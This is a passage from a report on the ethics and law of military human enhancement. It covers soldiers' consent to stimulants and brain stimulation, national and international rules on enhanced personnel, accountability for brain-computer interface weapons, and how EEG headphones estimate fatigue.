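The article says the device would have to work reliably, and that side effects would weaken the case. Brain stimulation has caused skin reactions and a few blackouts and seizures. The Army's trial in rested soldiers found that one form of stimulation made them take more risks, which is not clearly a moral improvement. Better attention might also help someone carry out a bad order more efficiently. So no existing headset seems to meet the article's conditions.

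Even if the device were perfect, showing that a soldier ought to accept it would not show that a commander may force the soldier to do so. The commander may require the soldier to use the weapon because commanders have the authority to choose equipment. It is less clear that this authority extends to altering the soldier's brain, even temporarily.

The third argument is that recruits know they will have to follow orders, perhaps to their deaths, so by enlisting they consent in advance to giving up some later choices. The article acknowledges that the argument fails for conscripts and is weaker for people who enlisted because they had few other options. It is also weak for technology that did not exist when a soldier enlisted. Someone who joined in 2010 could foresee being shot at, but not wearing a headset that adjusts its own stimulation. The article concludes that soldiers' right to refuse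 may shrink in some circumstances but does not disappear.

### When a refusal puts comrades at risk

The article adds that a soldier has more reason to accept an enhancement if it improves a team's chance of survival. Gross similarly argues that a civilian who refuses protective drugs or vaccines may die, but a soldier who refuses them may weaken the entire force. Lin and colleagues reply that civilians who refuse vaccines endanger others too, but they agree that the individual's welfare does not come first in the military.

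Suppose four soldiers at a remote post take turns keeping watch at night, and one refuses to wear the alertness headset issued to each of them. Assume a tired sentry would miss an approaching enemy 10 per cent of the time without the headset and 6 per cent with it, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of an approach during this soldier's watch each night. The refusal raises the nightly chance of an undetected approach from 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, an extra risk of 1 in 500. Over thirty nights, the extra risk adds up to about 6 per cent, and the other three could fairly resent it.

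They can, though, demand a competent sentry, and the headset is only one way to provide one. If two people without headsets kept watch together and their lapses were independent, both would miss the enemy only 1 per cent of the time. Tired people's lapses probably coincide more than that, and pairing sentries leaves soldiers less time to sleep. But if the commander can assign a spare soldier, shorten the watches or give the person who refused a daytime job, the headset isn't necessary.

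The hardest case is a post where no one can replace a soldier who refuses the headset, and there the reason for refusing matters. A soldier who had a blinding headache in a trial session would be a worse sentry wearing it, so forcing the soldier to wear it would defeat the purpose. If the soldier only dislikes the idea, the comrades' claim is stronger, and some people would think an order justified.

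The case also shows the difference between two kinds of pressure. The danger to comrades is part of the situation, and a person can still choose freely in the face of it, just as a parent can freely donate a kidney to a dying child. A threat to someone's next promotion is a penalty that the institution has added and could remove. Commanders can legitimately explain the danger. They can also take an exhausted soldier off watch, as long as the rule covers everyone who is that tired, unlike the rule in the go-pill form. It would be better to ask for consent in private, before the team forms, so that a refusal doesn't leave a post short.

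### Is the enhancement necessary?

The philosophers Blake Hereth and Nicholas Evans conclude in *Can We Justify Military Enhancements? Some Yes, Most No* (2022) that some military enhancements can be justified but most cannot. They also contributed to *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (Moreno, Gross and colleagues, 2022), which proposes two tests for research on enhancement. The technology must be necessary, meaning that nothing else would achieve the same result at lower cost, and its medical and military benefits must outweigh the risks.

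Much current research would struggle to pass the first test. Moreno and colleagues criticise the RAND study of brain-computer interfaces by Binnendijk and colleagues for asking specialists which functions would be useful for clearing a building and evacuating the wounded, but not whether existing equipment could do the same job. They also cite a 2019 consent form for an Army study of anti-fatigue drugs, which stated only that volunteers would contribute to medical knowledge about possible uses in military operations. Since healthy volunteers get little or no medical benefit, the military benefit has to justify the risk, but the form hardly described that benefit.

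Moreno and colleagues express more confidence than the 2020 article does that soldiers can consent. They accept that rank and peer pressure can undermine consent, and want independent monitors to guard against this. But they argue that soldiers can make sound decisions, and so are not vulnerable in the way children or prisoners are. They would not rule out even brain implants in advance, although they cite estimates that surgical complications occur in 20 to 40 per cent of operations and hardware problems in 24 to 50 per cent.

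This only partly answers the comparison with prisoners. Most adult prisoners can also make sound decisions, and research rules protect them mainly because of the pressure they are under. Soldiers may likewise be fully capable of deciding but still find it hard to refuse. The two articles therefore disagree less than they seem to, and mostly about how well using monitors and excluding superiors can relieve the pressure.

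A larger difficulty is that volunteers must weigh a risk to their own health against a military benefit they cannot check. When the military tells a private that a device is vital to national defence, it is speaking as an employer that wants volunteers. An ethics review board could examine the claim, but according to Lin and colleagues, commanders choose the members of military boards. When boards assess a study's risks, federal rules also direct them to ignore the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. Someone outside the project would need security clearance and expertise to judge whether the device is necessary.

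AI makes disclosure harder still. A brain-computer interface that learns from its user may behave differently after six months, and Moreno and colleagues warn that new risks can build up as it adapts. The volunteer consented to the device as it was on the first day. Researchers could ask for consent again whenever the device's behaviour changes substantially, but only if they detect the change.

### Special operations volunteers

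Gielas's *Wounds and Vulnerabilities* looks at US special operations forces, who are likely to receive military brain-computer interfaces first. They make up about 3 per cent of the military. They serve for about 14 years and 93 per cent deploy to combat zones, compared with 6 years and 51 per cent for conventional troops. Repeated exposure to blasts has left many with brain injuries.

Several things make military operators vulnerable as research volunteers. They put the mission first and often hide injuries, in what one officer calls a "show no weakness" culture. Many avoid treatment because they fear being separated from their unit. A badly wounded operator for whom other treatments have failed may also see a trial as the last hope of recovering lost abilities, and so play down its risks.

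Gielas nevertheless favours voluntary trials of medical interfaces for these troops, because the devices might help them and taking part could restore a sense of purpose. To improve consent, Gielas recommends explaining the technology over several sessions and asking volunteers to imagine how living with the device might change them. Volunteers should also know that a year in a trial could take 480 hours, and that losing a device that works well, as Rita Leggett did, can be distressing. Gielas wants Special Operations Command to settle the terms of later care before any trial begins.

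These are sensible precautions, and the case for treating an injury is stronger than the case for enhancing a healthy soldier. But Gielas also calls wounded operators' determination to return to service a valuable resource that the command should harness. That determination also makes it hard for them to refuse a trial. In one study, 58 per cent of special forces amputees stayed in service, the highest rate of any group, so the hope of returning is realistic for many. If they believe that joining improves their chances of returning, declining will seem like giving up a career. The command could reduce this pressure by having civilian hospitals recruit volunteers, and by withholding the names of those who decline from anyone who decides whether they are fit for duty.

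### Protections that do not rely on consent

Consent may be the wrong safeguard to rely on if rank, loyalty and injury all weaken it. Soldiers arguably need protections that work whether or not they feel able to refuse. The main candidates are a limit on risk, an independent doctor and guaranteed compensation.

Both a limit on harm and independent medical oversight have support in this debate. Harlan thought the state could not compel anyone to accept a vaccine that would seriously damage their health, and a similar limit on enhancement would protect soldiers too loyal to refuse it. Under the proposal by Annas and Annas, a doctor could refuse to prescribe what a commander wanted. British military research already has an independent medical officer who watches over participants.

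Lin and colleagues give an example that, perhaps unintentionally, supports compensation. They imagine a virus that makes each soldier stronger, a gain worth $10,000, but gives 20 per cent of them a severe flu costing $5,000. The expected cost is $1,000 per soldier, which leaves a net benefit of $9,000. This calculation combines a gain that may go mostly to the army with a loss that falls on one soldier in five. The army could repay every sick soldier in full and still be $9,000 ahead for each soldier treated. If the army orders an enhancement because the benefits exceed the costs, it can afford to compensate the soldiers who bear them.

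These protections would help, but they do not replace the right to refuse. A risk limit is based on what is known about people in general, so it cannot reflect a soldier's own reasons for refusing, such as a sister with epilepsy or a strong dislike of having a current passed through the head. Independent doctors may still face pressure from aviators who want a drug, as Ediger observed. Nobody can set a reliable limit for a device whose long-term effects are unknown.

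Requiring consent also forces an institution to explain itself. The Gulf War waiver of consent for pyridostigmine was one rushed case, but information sheets and dose records were missing, which suggests that other protections do not automatically get stronger when an institution can skip consent. Armed forces should probably meet the risk limit and guarantee compensation before they offer an enhancement, and still let people decline it.

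### What evidence would decide it

Much of this dispute is about how soldiers behave and how commanders respond, which armed forces could measure. They would need to record how many people accepted an enhancement, how many declined, and what happened to each group afterwards. Air Force Special Operations Command's regular reviews of go-pill use may already contain some of this data.

A low refusal rate would prove little, since soldiers might accept because they feel trapped or because they like the product. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning units to make the offer either in the usual way or in private, with commanders seeing only totals. If many more soldiers declined in private, pressure from superiors or comrades must be affecting the usual answers. If the rates were similar, Moreno and colleagues would have good grounds for their confidence in soldiers' consent.

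Penalties are harder to detect because few will be official. Researchers could compare the later assignments, flying hours and promotions of people who declined and similar people who accepted. If 60 per cent of those who accept were promoted, against 50 per cent of those who decline, a study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Some services prescribe go pills so rarely that researchers would have to pool many years of records from several services.

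The argument that refusal endangers comrades needs evidence. Safety investigators could compare accidents and missed targets between crews in which everyone accepted the enhancement and crews in which someone declined, after allowing for fatigue and mission length. If the difference were large and extra rest or staff could not remove it, the case for requiring the enhancement would be much stronger. If there were little or no difference, commanders could let people refuse with almost no harm to anyone else.

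## 2018 to 2026: national and international rules for enhanced personnel

While ethicists argued over whether soldiers can refuse an enhancement, several governments and international bodies published their own answers. France's is the most detailed. Most of these texts are only advice. The treaties that bind states date from the 1960s and 1970s, when negotiators were thinking about prisoners, medical experiments and conventional weapons.

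### What the French ethics committee permits and forbids

In January 2020 the French armed forces ministry asked its Defence Ethics Committee, a group of 18 civilians and military figures, to consider the "augmented soldier". The committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) accepts augmentation in principle, partly because France might otherwise fall behind, and sets out 17 guidelines. The committee uses "augmentation" more broadly than most writers use "enhancement", to cover vaccines and malaria drugs as well as stimulants and implants.

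Before using an augmentation, the high command has to weigh its risks against its benefits, compare it with other solutions and write a doctrine for its use. Relaxation techniques, for example, might reduce stress well enough without a drug. Augmentation may not serve as an excuse for cutting the forces' resources or, except in unusual circumstances, for lengthening duty hours. That rule addresses a problem from the Gulf War, when American pilots took go pills that partly made up for their schedule.

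French law normally requires a patient's consent to any medical intervention, but soldiers also have a duty to obey. The committee keeps consent as the general rule but lets the command override it in justified cases, which must be formally defined at the "appropriate level". The command should consider the type of augmentation, its risks, the military benefit and the situation. French forces already compel soldiers to accept vaccines and malaria treatment, but stimulants still require each soldier's consent.

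The committee bases this last rule on its view that refusing caffeine does no harm to operations, because many soldiers can manage without it. During the 2011 campaign in Libya, 37 per cent of French air force pilots did not take slow-release caffeine, even though they flew at night. This is one of the few published figures on how many people go without a military stimulant, though some of those pilots may not have needed it. The committee's reasoning also leaves the right to refuse somewhat insecure, because if a future drug worked so well that people without it burdened their unit, the same argument would favour ordering them to take it.

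Even when the command overrides consent, it must tell soldiers about the risks in advance and record that it did. Doctors must monitor the soldiers' health over the long term, because evidence of harm may appear years later. US troops in the Gulf War mostly got neither the information nor the records.

The opinion is weaker on soldiers who refuse augmentation. The committee worries about "implicit coercion" by comrades and superiors, and asks commanders to ensure that augmentation excludes nobody from a group. But it also wants them to augment everyone with the same duties in the same way, with exceptions for people who are medically unfit or react badly but not for a fit soldier who refuses. A commander who wanted a uniform team would have to press that soldier to agree or find a replacement, and none of the guidelines protects the soldier's posting or promotion.

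The committee tells the forces to "always seek" reversibility but admits that nobody can guarantee it. Soldiers could use the rest period after a mission to get out of the habit of using an augmentation. The committee also bans any augmentation that would jeopardise a return to civilian life, and gives the deliberately extreme example of a soldier with a prosthetic arm that is also a weapon and cannot be removed. The guidelines cover the body and dependence fairly well, but none of them addresses who may keep or use neural data.

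Several other bans apply even if the soldier consents. The forces may not use genetic modification for augmentation, or anything that would weaken a soldier's controlled use of force or free will when firing. They also may not use an augmentation before anyone has researched its effects, and the committee rejects the argument that soldiers who might have to die for their country can accept any lesser risk. The ban on weakening free will is harder to apply because the opinion contains no test for it. It is unclear, for example, whether the ban covers stimulation that makes people take more risks, as one form did in the US Army's trial on rested soldiers.

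### Headsets fall largely outside the French rules

The opinion covers only enhancements that cross the "body barrier". It applies to slow-release caffeine and brain implants, but not to virtual-reality headsets, drone cockpits or exoskeletons that need no surgery. The committee also left out neurofeedback, in which people watch a display of their own brain activity and learn to regulate it, because the technique is non-invasive and the soldier knowingly takes part.

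By that reasoning, a cap that only records brain activity is also outside the rules. France's careful guidelines therefore cover a caffeine capsule but not a headset that reports a soldier's attention to a supervisor. The opinion does not mention transcranial stimulation, which is a borderline case because the electrodes stay on the skin but some of the current enters the brain.

In its opinion on enhanced soldiers, the Defence Ethics Committee acknowledged that digital equipment might affect soldiers' judgement but left the question for later. It issued an opinion on combatants' digital environment in 2022, and its *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) added nine principles and twelve guidelines on AI. A brain-computer interface that uses AI to decode an implant's signals and display the result could fall under all three opinions.

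### How much force the French opinion has

The opinion is advice to the minister. Florence Parly, then the minister, largely adopted it in a December 2020 speech. According to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' text, she said that informed consent would be the norm, that any exception would need justification and that augmentations would have to be reversible, which is stricter than the opinion's "always seek". She also said that invasive augmentations, beyond caffeine and vaccines, were not on the forces' agenda, and that they would rather put a chip in a uniform than under the skin.

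A minister's speech does not bind later ministers. In May 2023, *Amendement n° 1581* (Balanant, 2023) proposed adding a sentence to the report annexed to the military planning law that would require innovations for augmented soldiers to respect the committee's recommendations. Balanant, a member of the National Assembly, then withdrew the amendment. In December 2025, the committee's president, Bernard Pêcheur, told deputies that the committee's purpose was to explain ethical challenges and propose options, not to punish misconduct (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 27*, 2025).

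The binding rules, which are older and narrower, include the Civil Code's requirement of consent, the code of ethics for military doctors and a 2015 ministry instruction on alertness drugs. A French soldier whose commander ignored the opinion would have to rely on one of these.

### Britain, Germany and NATO

In 2021 the British defence ministry's think tank and the German armed forces' planning office published a joint study, *Human Augmentation*. It offers a way of thinking about the subject and a basis for further research, but it does not set rules or represent official policy. Its central idea is that planners should treat a person as a platform, much as they treat a ship or aircraft, and understand that person's body, mind and social ties before trying to enhance them.

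The study also argues that national interest, more than any explicit ethical argument, may decide whether countries use augmentation. This is plausible as a prediction, but as guidance it is nearly the opposite of the French approach, because an argument from national interest has no obvious limit, whereas the French committee named things it would not accept even in an emergency.

NATO's defence ministers adopted a strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement in February 2024. NATO (2024) released a public version that April and described the strategy as the first international one of its kind. It aims to guide responsible use by allied forces and improve their defences against hostile use. According to JD Supra's *Decoded Technology Law Insights*, a lawyers' newsletter, the strategy has six core principles, the first of which is lawfulness.

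The strategy is a policy commitment, not a treaty, and members have to carry it out through their own laws and orders. Its principles are too general to settle whether a commander may ground a pilot who declines a pill. In its session plan for a biotechnology conference, NATO (2025) still asked participants how to define human enhancement in defence and how the alliance's principles should guide its use. Organisers often ask basic questions to start a discussion, so this is only weak evidence that members disagree, but it suggests that much of the practical work remained.

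Funding may give such principles more force than the strategy does. The NATO Innovation Fund invests in start-ups whose technology has both civilian and military uses. Its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) includes an appendix on NATO's "Principles of Responsible Use", a label the alliance also applies to its principles for AI. A start-up that needs the money has a reason to build in an off switch or a limit on data storage that no ally's law yet requires.

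Few of the bodies writing principles have asked the people who would use enhancement products. Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) did so in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, using nine focus groups and a survey of 43 serving personnel. They asked how important and appropriate participants found nine principles, including necessity, informed consent, privacy and continuing review. The sample is far too small to represent any armed force, but the method would be easy to repeat on a larger scale.

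### China's guidance and its military interest

China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for research on brain-computer interfaces in February 2024. The guidelines call for ethics review and informed consent, and favour research that restores lost functions. They also allow some research on non-medical enhancement, such as regulating attention, sleep or memory, if regulation is strict and the benefit is clear. Armed forces are interested in much the same abilities.

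The guidelines are advice on research and contain no separate procedure for soldiers. There appears to be no public record of whether Chinese military laboratories follow them, so they are poor evidence of whether the military protects volunteers.

China's military interest in brain-computer interfaces is well documented, but its military use of them is not. Davis and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military medical researchers are working on the interfaces and on monitoring fighters' brain waves, as part of a plan for what the Chinese forces call "intelligentized warfare". Gielas wrote on the Red Cross's law and policy blog in August 2025 that both China and the United States were field-testing interfaces, but did not describe a particular Chinese test. Gielas also noted that China decided in March 2025 to create standard fee categories for implanting and removing the devices. This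 is a civilian health measure, though it could give the forces more experienced surgeons and better devices.

Davis and colleagues argue that China's "ethical flexibility" could let it overtake the United States. Their main example is the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, which exposed weak oversight. But the scientist responsible was a civilian, and a Chinese court sent him to prison, so the case provides little evidence about what happens in a military laboratory. American officials also have an obvious interest in believing that a rival is about to pull ahead.

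### Civilian recommendations and neural-data laws

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in December 2019. Under its nine principles, governments and companies should assess safety, protect personal brain data, strengthen oversight bodies and watch for misuse. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its own recommendation in November 2025. The agency emphasised mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warned employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or build profiles of staff.

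Neither recommendation is binding, so each government can decide whether to apply them to its armed forces. UNESCO members must, however, submit its recommendations to their national authorities. The United States has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

Laws on neural data have more force but mostly do not apply to the military. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024. Those laws regulate businesses, so they do not cover the Pentagon even without a military exemption. The European Union's data protection regulation does not cover national-security activities, and its AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Britain's Data Protection Act has an explicit exemption for national security and defence. In the United States, the federal health privacy rule lets doctors give commanders medical information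 about service members when a mission requires it.

Chile has gone furthest in protecting civilians. In 2021 it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi, through a consumer headset. The ruling shows that a court can enforce such a right against a company whose product the user bought, but a soldier whose unit owns both the headset and the recordings would have a much harder case.

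### When experiments on personnel are lawful

Moulin (2021), in *Doctors Playing Gods?*, finds no treaty specifically on human enhancement experiments, but argues that existing law limits them. The law of war allows experiments on prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands only when their own health requires it. Human rights law requires free consent and a reasonable balance of risk and benefit for experiments on anyone else.

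The consent rule comes from Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which bans medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent. States may not suspend the rule, even in an emergency. In 2006 the UN committee that monitors the covenant criticised the American law that lets the President waive consent for investigational drugs, although it noted that no President had yet used the power. The criticism does not bind the United States. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

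Like the American research rules, Article 7 covers experiments but not devices that an army issues for routine use.

Davis and colleagues rely on another treaty, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. They say it may outlaw even voluntary enhancements, because it prohibits medical procedures that a person's health does not require. This reading seems mistaken, since the rule protects people in the power of an enemy and people detained because of the conflict, not a country's own troops serving in the ordinary way.

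The rule could still matter to an enhanced soldier after capture. Suppose a prisoner has an implant that may still be transmitting or controlling a drone. The captors would want to remove it, but the Protocol seems to forbid surgery for purely military reasons. They could block the signal instead, if that would not injure the prisoner. Captured soldiers are normally entitled to protection because they have stopped fighting, and it is unclear whether someone who can still launch an attack by thought has done so.

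At least one court has enforced human rights law for a soldier used in military tests. Thomas Roche took part in mustard gas and nerve gas tests at Porton Down in Britain in the early 1960s. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had violated his right to private life because it had no effective procedure for telling him what risks he had faced. By nine votes to eight, the court rejected his complaint about the British law that had kept him from suing, so Roche, like James Stanley, still could not sue.

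### Is an enhanced soldier a weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to decide whether international law would prohibit its use. France, Britain, Germany and China are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it has its own similar review. The duty starts at the research stage, so a state cannot lawfully wait until a device is ready to issue.

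Lawyers disagree about which enhancements count as means or methods of warfare. The French committee would review a weapon built into a prosthesis as a means of warfare and a brain implant that controls an armed drone as a method. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's *No More Humans?* quotes a broader view, that a soldier with implanted electrodes becomes part of the weapon system because the two are so hard to separate. The legal scholars Heather Harrison Dinniss and Jann Kleffner, whom Davis and colleagues cite, think the technology may be a weapon but the person probably isn't.

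Their view makes more sense because reviewers can test a decoder, change its design or reject it, but they cannot reject a human being. Treating the person as a component also raises the risk Gielas describes, that armed forces will come to see soldiers with implants as biological "platforms" and protect them less. The law does not require this, since a pilot flying a bomber keeps the protections due to a person. But the British-German study uses the same word, which shows how easily planners can start to think this way.

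Under any of these views, an enhancement that only improves memory or alertness is likely to count as personal equipment and escape review. So is software that summarises reports, unless it feeds into choosing targets. The review would also be poorly suited to protecting the user, because it focuses on what a weapon does to the enemy and to civilians. A device that causes seizures in its user could pass. A reviewer could still ask whether the soldiers had consented, since Article 36 refers to every rule of international law that applies to the state.

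### Who answers for an unlawful act through a brain-computer interface

With an ordinary weapon, investigators can usually start from a physical act, such as pulling a trigger. A brain-computer interface replaces that act with a decoder's estimate of what the user's brain activity means. Gielas points out that a wrongful killing might result from the user's intention, a broken device or a decoding error, and that it may be hard to tell which.

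Even a small error rate can matter. Suppose a decoder checks once a second whether a drone operator intends to fire, and wrongly detects that intention once in 1,000 checks. It would send three or four false commands in an hour of 3,600 checks. A second step, such as pressing a button, would stop almost all of them. An officer who knew the error rate and approved the design without that step would bear more of the blame than an operator who never meant to fire.

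Either of them might be hard to convict under international criminal law. War crimes usually require intent and knowledge, so the operator has probably not committed one. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but perhaps not if the operator committed none. Domestic military law is more flexible. The US Air Force punished Harry Schmidt for dereliction of duty after the bombing at Tarnak Farm without having to prove that he meant to kill allies. The state also remains responsible under Additional Protocol I for everything its forces do, and may owe compensation.

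Unconscious brain signals are even harder to govern. Moulin describes an American project to detect threats using a brain response that can occur before a person is aware of noticing anything. Using that response to draw someone's attention to a spot on a screen is reasonable, since the person can then look again. If the same signal fired a weapon, nobody would have decided to attack. UNIDIR's *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists human control over weapons among neurotechnology's main areas of risk.

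The legal scholar Noll argued in 2014 that brain-controlled weapons undermine the law of war altogether. In Noll's view, the law assumes that thinking happens in one person and is tied to language, so when humans and machines share the thinking, no one can say whether a future weapon is lawful. Davis and colleagues report the more common opinion that existing rules on accountability still apply to enhanced soldiers. Noll's conclusion seems too strong for a device that makes its user confirm each shot, because a person still recognisably makes the decision, but it is more convincing for weapons that respond to unconscious signals.

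Gielas suggests that interfaces could also help investigators by recording a soldier's stress and mental workload at the moment of a disputed attack. Such a record could be useful but, like the drug screen after Tarnak Farm, it would not establish why someone acted, and high stress would not show whether they meant to fire. The soldier would also be carrying a device that collects evidence that could be used in a prosecution, which is a good reason to decide who controls the recordings before anyone wears one.

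Legal work on these problems has grown quickly. *The Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare* (Boothby, 2026), by a retired British air commodore, collects the positions of states and international bodies and assesses the legal effects of systems they may build. The Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at West Point, carries a series of responses to the book on its *Emerging Technologies* page, covering liability, hacking, interrogation and human rights. *Neurotechnology & the law* (Lloyd and Lambert, 2026) still identifies "profound gaps" in the law on combatant status, command responsibility and criminal liability.

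### Proposals for stronger rules

Gielas thinks a worldwide ban on military interfaces would go too far because it could slow treatments for paralysis and brain disease. A narrower model is the 1995 treaty protocol that banned lasers designed to blind people permanently and left other military lasers lawful. States could similarly ban invasive interfaces for soldiers, or let interfaces control vehicles but not weapons. The second option seems easier to verify in a weapons review, though a camera drone can later be fitted with a bomb.

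Governments could also act alone by funding only interfaces that pass rigorous trials or by creating boards to certify them. The boards Gielas proposes would reward devices that reduce harm to civilians, so they would need a separate test for harm to the user.

Davis and colleagues make eight proposals for the United States. Five concern research funding, coordination, partnerships with companies, training and a board to review threats. The other three concern ethics: building consent and reversibility into designs, agreeing on red lines with allies, and leading talks on global rules. The red lines would include a ban on enhancement without consent, with sanctions and export controls for countries that break it.

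That ban would be stricter than its sponsors' own rules. The French opinion lets commanders override consent, and American law lets the President waive it for an investigational drug. Allies would have to either change those rules or define enhancement to exclude their own exceptions. The proposed threat review board has a similar gap, because its suggested members include cyber specialists, intelligence analysts and contractors, but nobody whose job is to represent service members.

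### Which rules bind, and whether anyone has used them

| Text | Force | Consent | Does it reach the armed forces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French opinion, 2020 | Advice, largely adopted in a minister's speech | The norm, but command can override it | Yes, for whatever crosses the body barrier |
| British-German study, 2021 | Research | Sets no rule | Written for them, but binds nobody |
| NATO strategy, 2024 | Policy agreed by defence ministers | Leaves procedures to members | Yes, through national rules |
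| Chinese guidelines, 2024 | Government guidance | Expected in research | No separate military procedure |
| OECD and UNESCO recommendations | Non-binding | Both support it | Only if a government chooses |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 7 | Treaty | Required, even in an emergency | Yes, for experiments |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Treaty | Not mentioned | Yes, for weapons, means and methods |

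The French opinion is the only one of the policy texts with detailed rules on reversibility and after-care. It also refers research to an ethics board within the armed forces ministry, whose members must by law be independent. But once research ends, the high command decides on enhancements with advice from its own medical corps, and no outside body has to approve the decision. None of the texts in the table guarantees compensation to people injured by an enhancement.

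There appears to be no public case of a state applying any of these rules to a soldier's brain-computer interface. No court has ruled on an order to wear one, and no government seems to have published a weapons review of one. Most governments keep such reviews secret, so some may exist. The nearest public precedents are Roche's case on chemical tests, Girardi's on a consumer headset, and the American cases on the anthrax vaccine.

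## 2020 to 2026: brain-sensing wearables and AI assistants enter service

By late 2026 the US forces were still testing headphones that record brain activity, but had already given most of their staff an AI assistant. Volunteers in the headphone research give informed consent, but no consent is required for the assistants, which reach far more people.

The clearest example of routine use is GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them he expected everyone to log in and make it part of their daily routine. Soldiers' wearable equipment has changed less. War on the Rocks' *Tracing the Future Soldier's Tech Stack* (2026) describes the Army's existing equipment as relatively modest. The article lists night vision and wearable sensors for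 health and performance as in use, and mentions brain technology only among research projects.

### Neurable's headphones

Neurable, a company in Boston, makes headphones with fabric electrodes that record brain activity. In June 2025 the Air Force awarded it $1,200,553 to adapt them for military use by February 2027. The award's public summary, *PRISM (Persistent Readiness Insight & Sensing for Mission optimization)* (2025), names Air Force Special Operations Command and the 194th Air Support Operations Group, an Air National Guard unit, as the customers. Personnel would wear a military hearing protector fitted with electrodes on duty and Neurable's commercial headphones off duty, so the software could collect data continuously.

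The software is supposed to estimate attention, stress, workload, fatigue and reaction time, and to detect mild brain injuries. According to *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026), a Military Times report, researchers look for brain activity that accompanies good or poor results on tests, such as memory tests taken with and without sleep deprivation. The finished system would alert wearers to important changes during the day so that they learn to adjust their behaviour. Adam Molnar, Neurable's co-founder, compares this to the Space Force's use of Garmin watches to track physical fitness.

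Space Force volunteers who wore the watches in a study that began in 2023 could skip the annual fitness test. If a unit offered a similar exemption for wearing brain-sensing headphones, some people might wear them mainly to get the exemption.

Off-duty recording also intrudes further into a pilot's private life than earlier fatigue countermeasures did. A go pill acts on a pilot around one mission, but brain-sensing headphones worn at home might reveal insomnia, a hangover or distress after a family argument. A commander has a good reason to know about these only if they affect the pilot's next flight.

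### How an EEG headphone produces a fatigue score

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. Neurable's algorithm is proprietary, but devices of this kind generally work in five steps:

1. Electrodes around the ears pick up voltages of a few tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt), which appear when many brain cells are active together. *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*, a review, notes that such devices cover only a small part of the head, so they miss much of what happens elsewhere.
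2. Software removes interference. Jaw muscles, eye movements, loose cushions and nearby electronics all produce voltages, and some are much larger than the brain's.
3. The software divides the recording into windows of a few seconds and measures the strength of the signal in several frequency bands. The main ones here are theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30).
4. A model turns these measurements into a score. Developers train it on recordings from people whose performance they know, and often adjust it to the wearer's own normal level. It may work badly for people unlike those in the training group.
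5. If the score crosses a threshold, the system alerts someone.

One simple fatigue index adds theta and alpha and divides the total by beta. Suppose a rested pilot has 20 units of theta, 10 of alpha and 15 of beta, which gives an index of 2. When the pilot is tired, theta rises to 30 and alpha to 15, so the index rises to 3. But if the tired pilot clenches their jaw and the muscles add 10 units to the beta band, the index falls to 1.8, which makes the pilot look less tired than when rested.

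Even a clean EEG signal can have several explanations. *Processing and analysis of portable EEG data for cognitive load assessment* lists theta and alpha among the signals that change with mental workload. Theta also tends to rise with drowsiness. In *Real-Time Brain Health Monitoring During Blast Overpressure Using EEG Integrated Hearing Protection*, Howell-Munson, Piper and colleagues at Neurable report that theta rose after people were near weapon blasts and increased over a week of exposure. A soldier with high theta on the last day of weapons training might be sleepy, working hard or showing the effects of the blasts.

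Screening for a rare condition also produces many false alarms. Suppose 5 of 100 aircrew are dangerously tired, and the system catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. Only 4 of its 13 or 14 alerts would be correct.

These errors matter more when people other than the wearer see the score. A wearer who feels fine can ignore a false alarm, but a commander may not want to risk ignoring it. The award summary provides for immediate feedback to both the wearer and the commander.

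### What the tests have shown so far

Most of the published evidence on Neurable's headphones comes from the company. *EEG-Based Focus Estimation Using Neurable's Enten Headphones and Analytics Platform*, a 2021 preprint, reported that an earlier model, the Enten, performed about as well as standard equipment. In one test, Neurable asked a participant to press a key whenever "BLUE" appeared in a series of words. The Enten and a research headset recorded similar brain responses.

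The Air Force Research Laboratory later ran two studies of the Enten. Piper (2026) summarised them for the company in *Real Science, No Mess*. In the first, people wore the Enten with a gel-based headset, and the two devices gave similar readings. In the second, researchers interrupted a demanding task with arithmetic problems. People's focus scores dropped and took 20 to 30 seconds to recover, and higher scores went with faster correct answers.

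These results on distraction are encouraging, but distraction comes and goes in seconds, while fatigue builds up over hours. Piper gives no sample sizes and describes no test of a fatigue score, although Neurable advertises a fatigue level alongside the focus score.

Tests of similar devices have had mixed results. *Evaluation of a Novel Wearable EEG/EOG Sensor for Real-Time Operator State Monitoring* (D'Alessandro, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested a flexible forehead sensor on six soldiers at the Army's aeromedical laboratory. Electrical noise made the brain recordings unusable, even though the researchers had cleaned the skin with alcohol and rubbed it with an abrasive gel. *Validation of Neuphony 8-channel EEG flex cap* found that a cap with dry electrodes could reproduce the main results of a 64-channel research system but was more susceptible to low-frequency noise. That is a drawback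 for measuring fatigue, because theta is a low-frequency signal.

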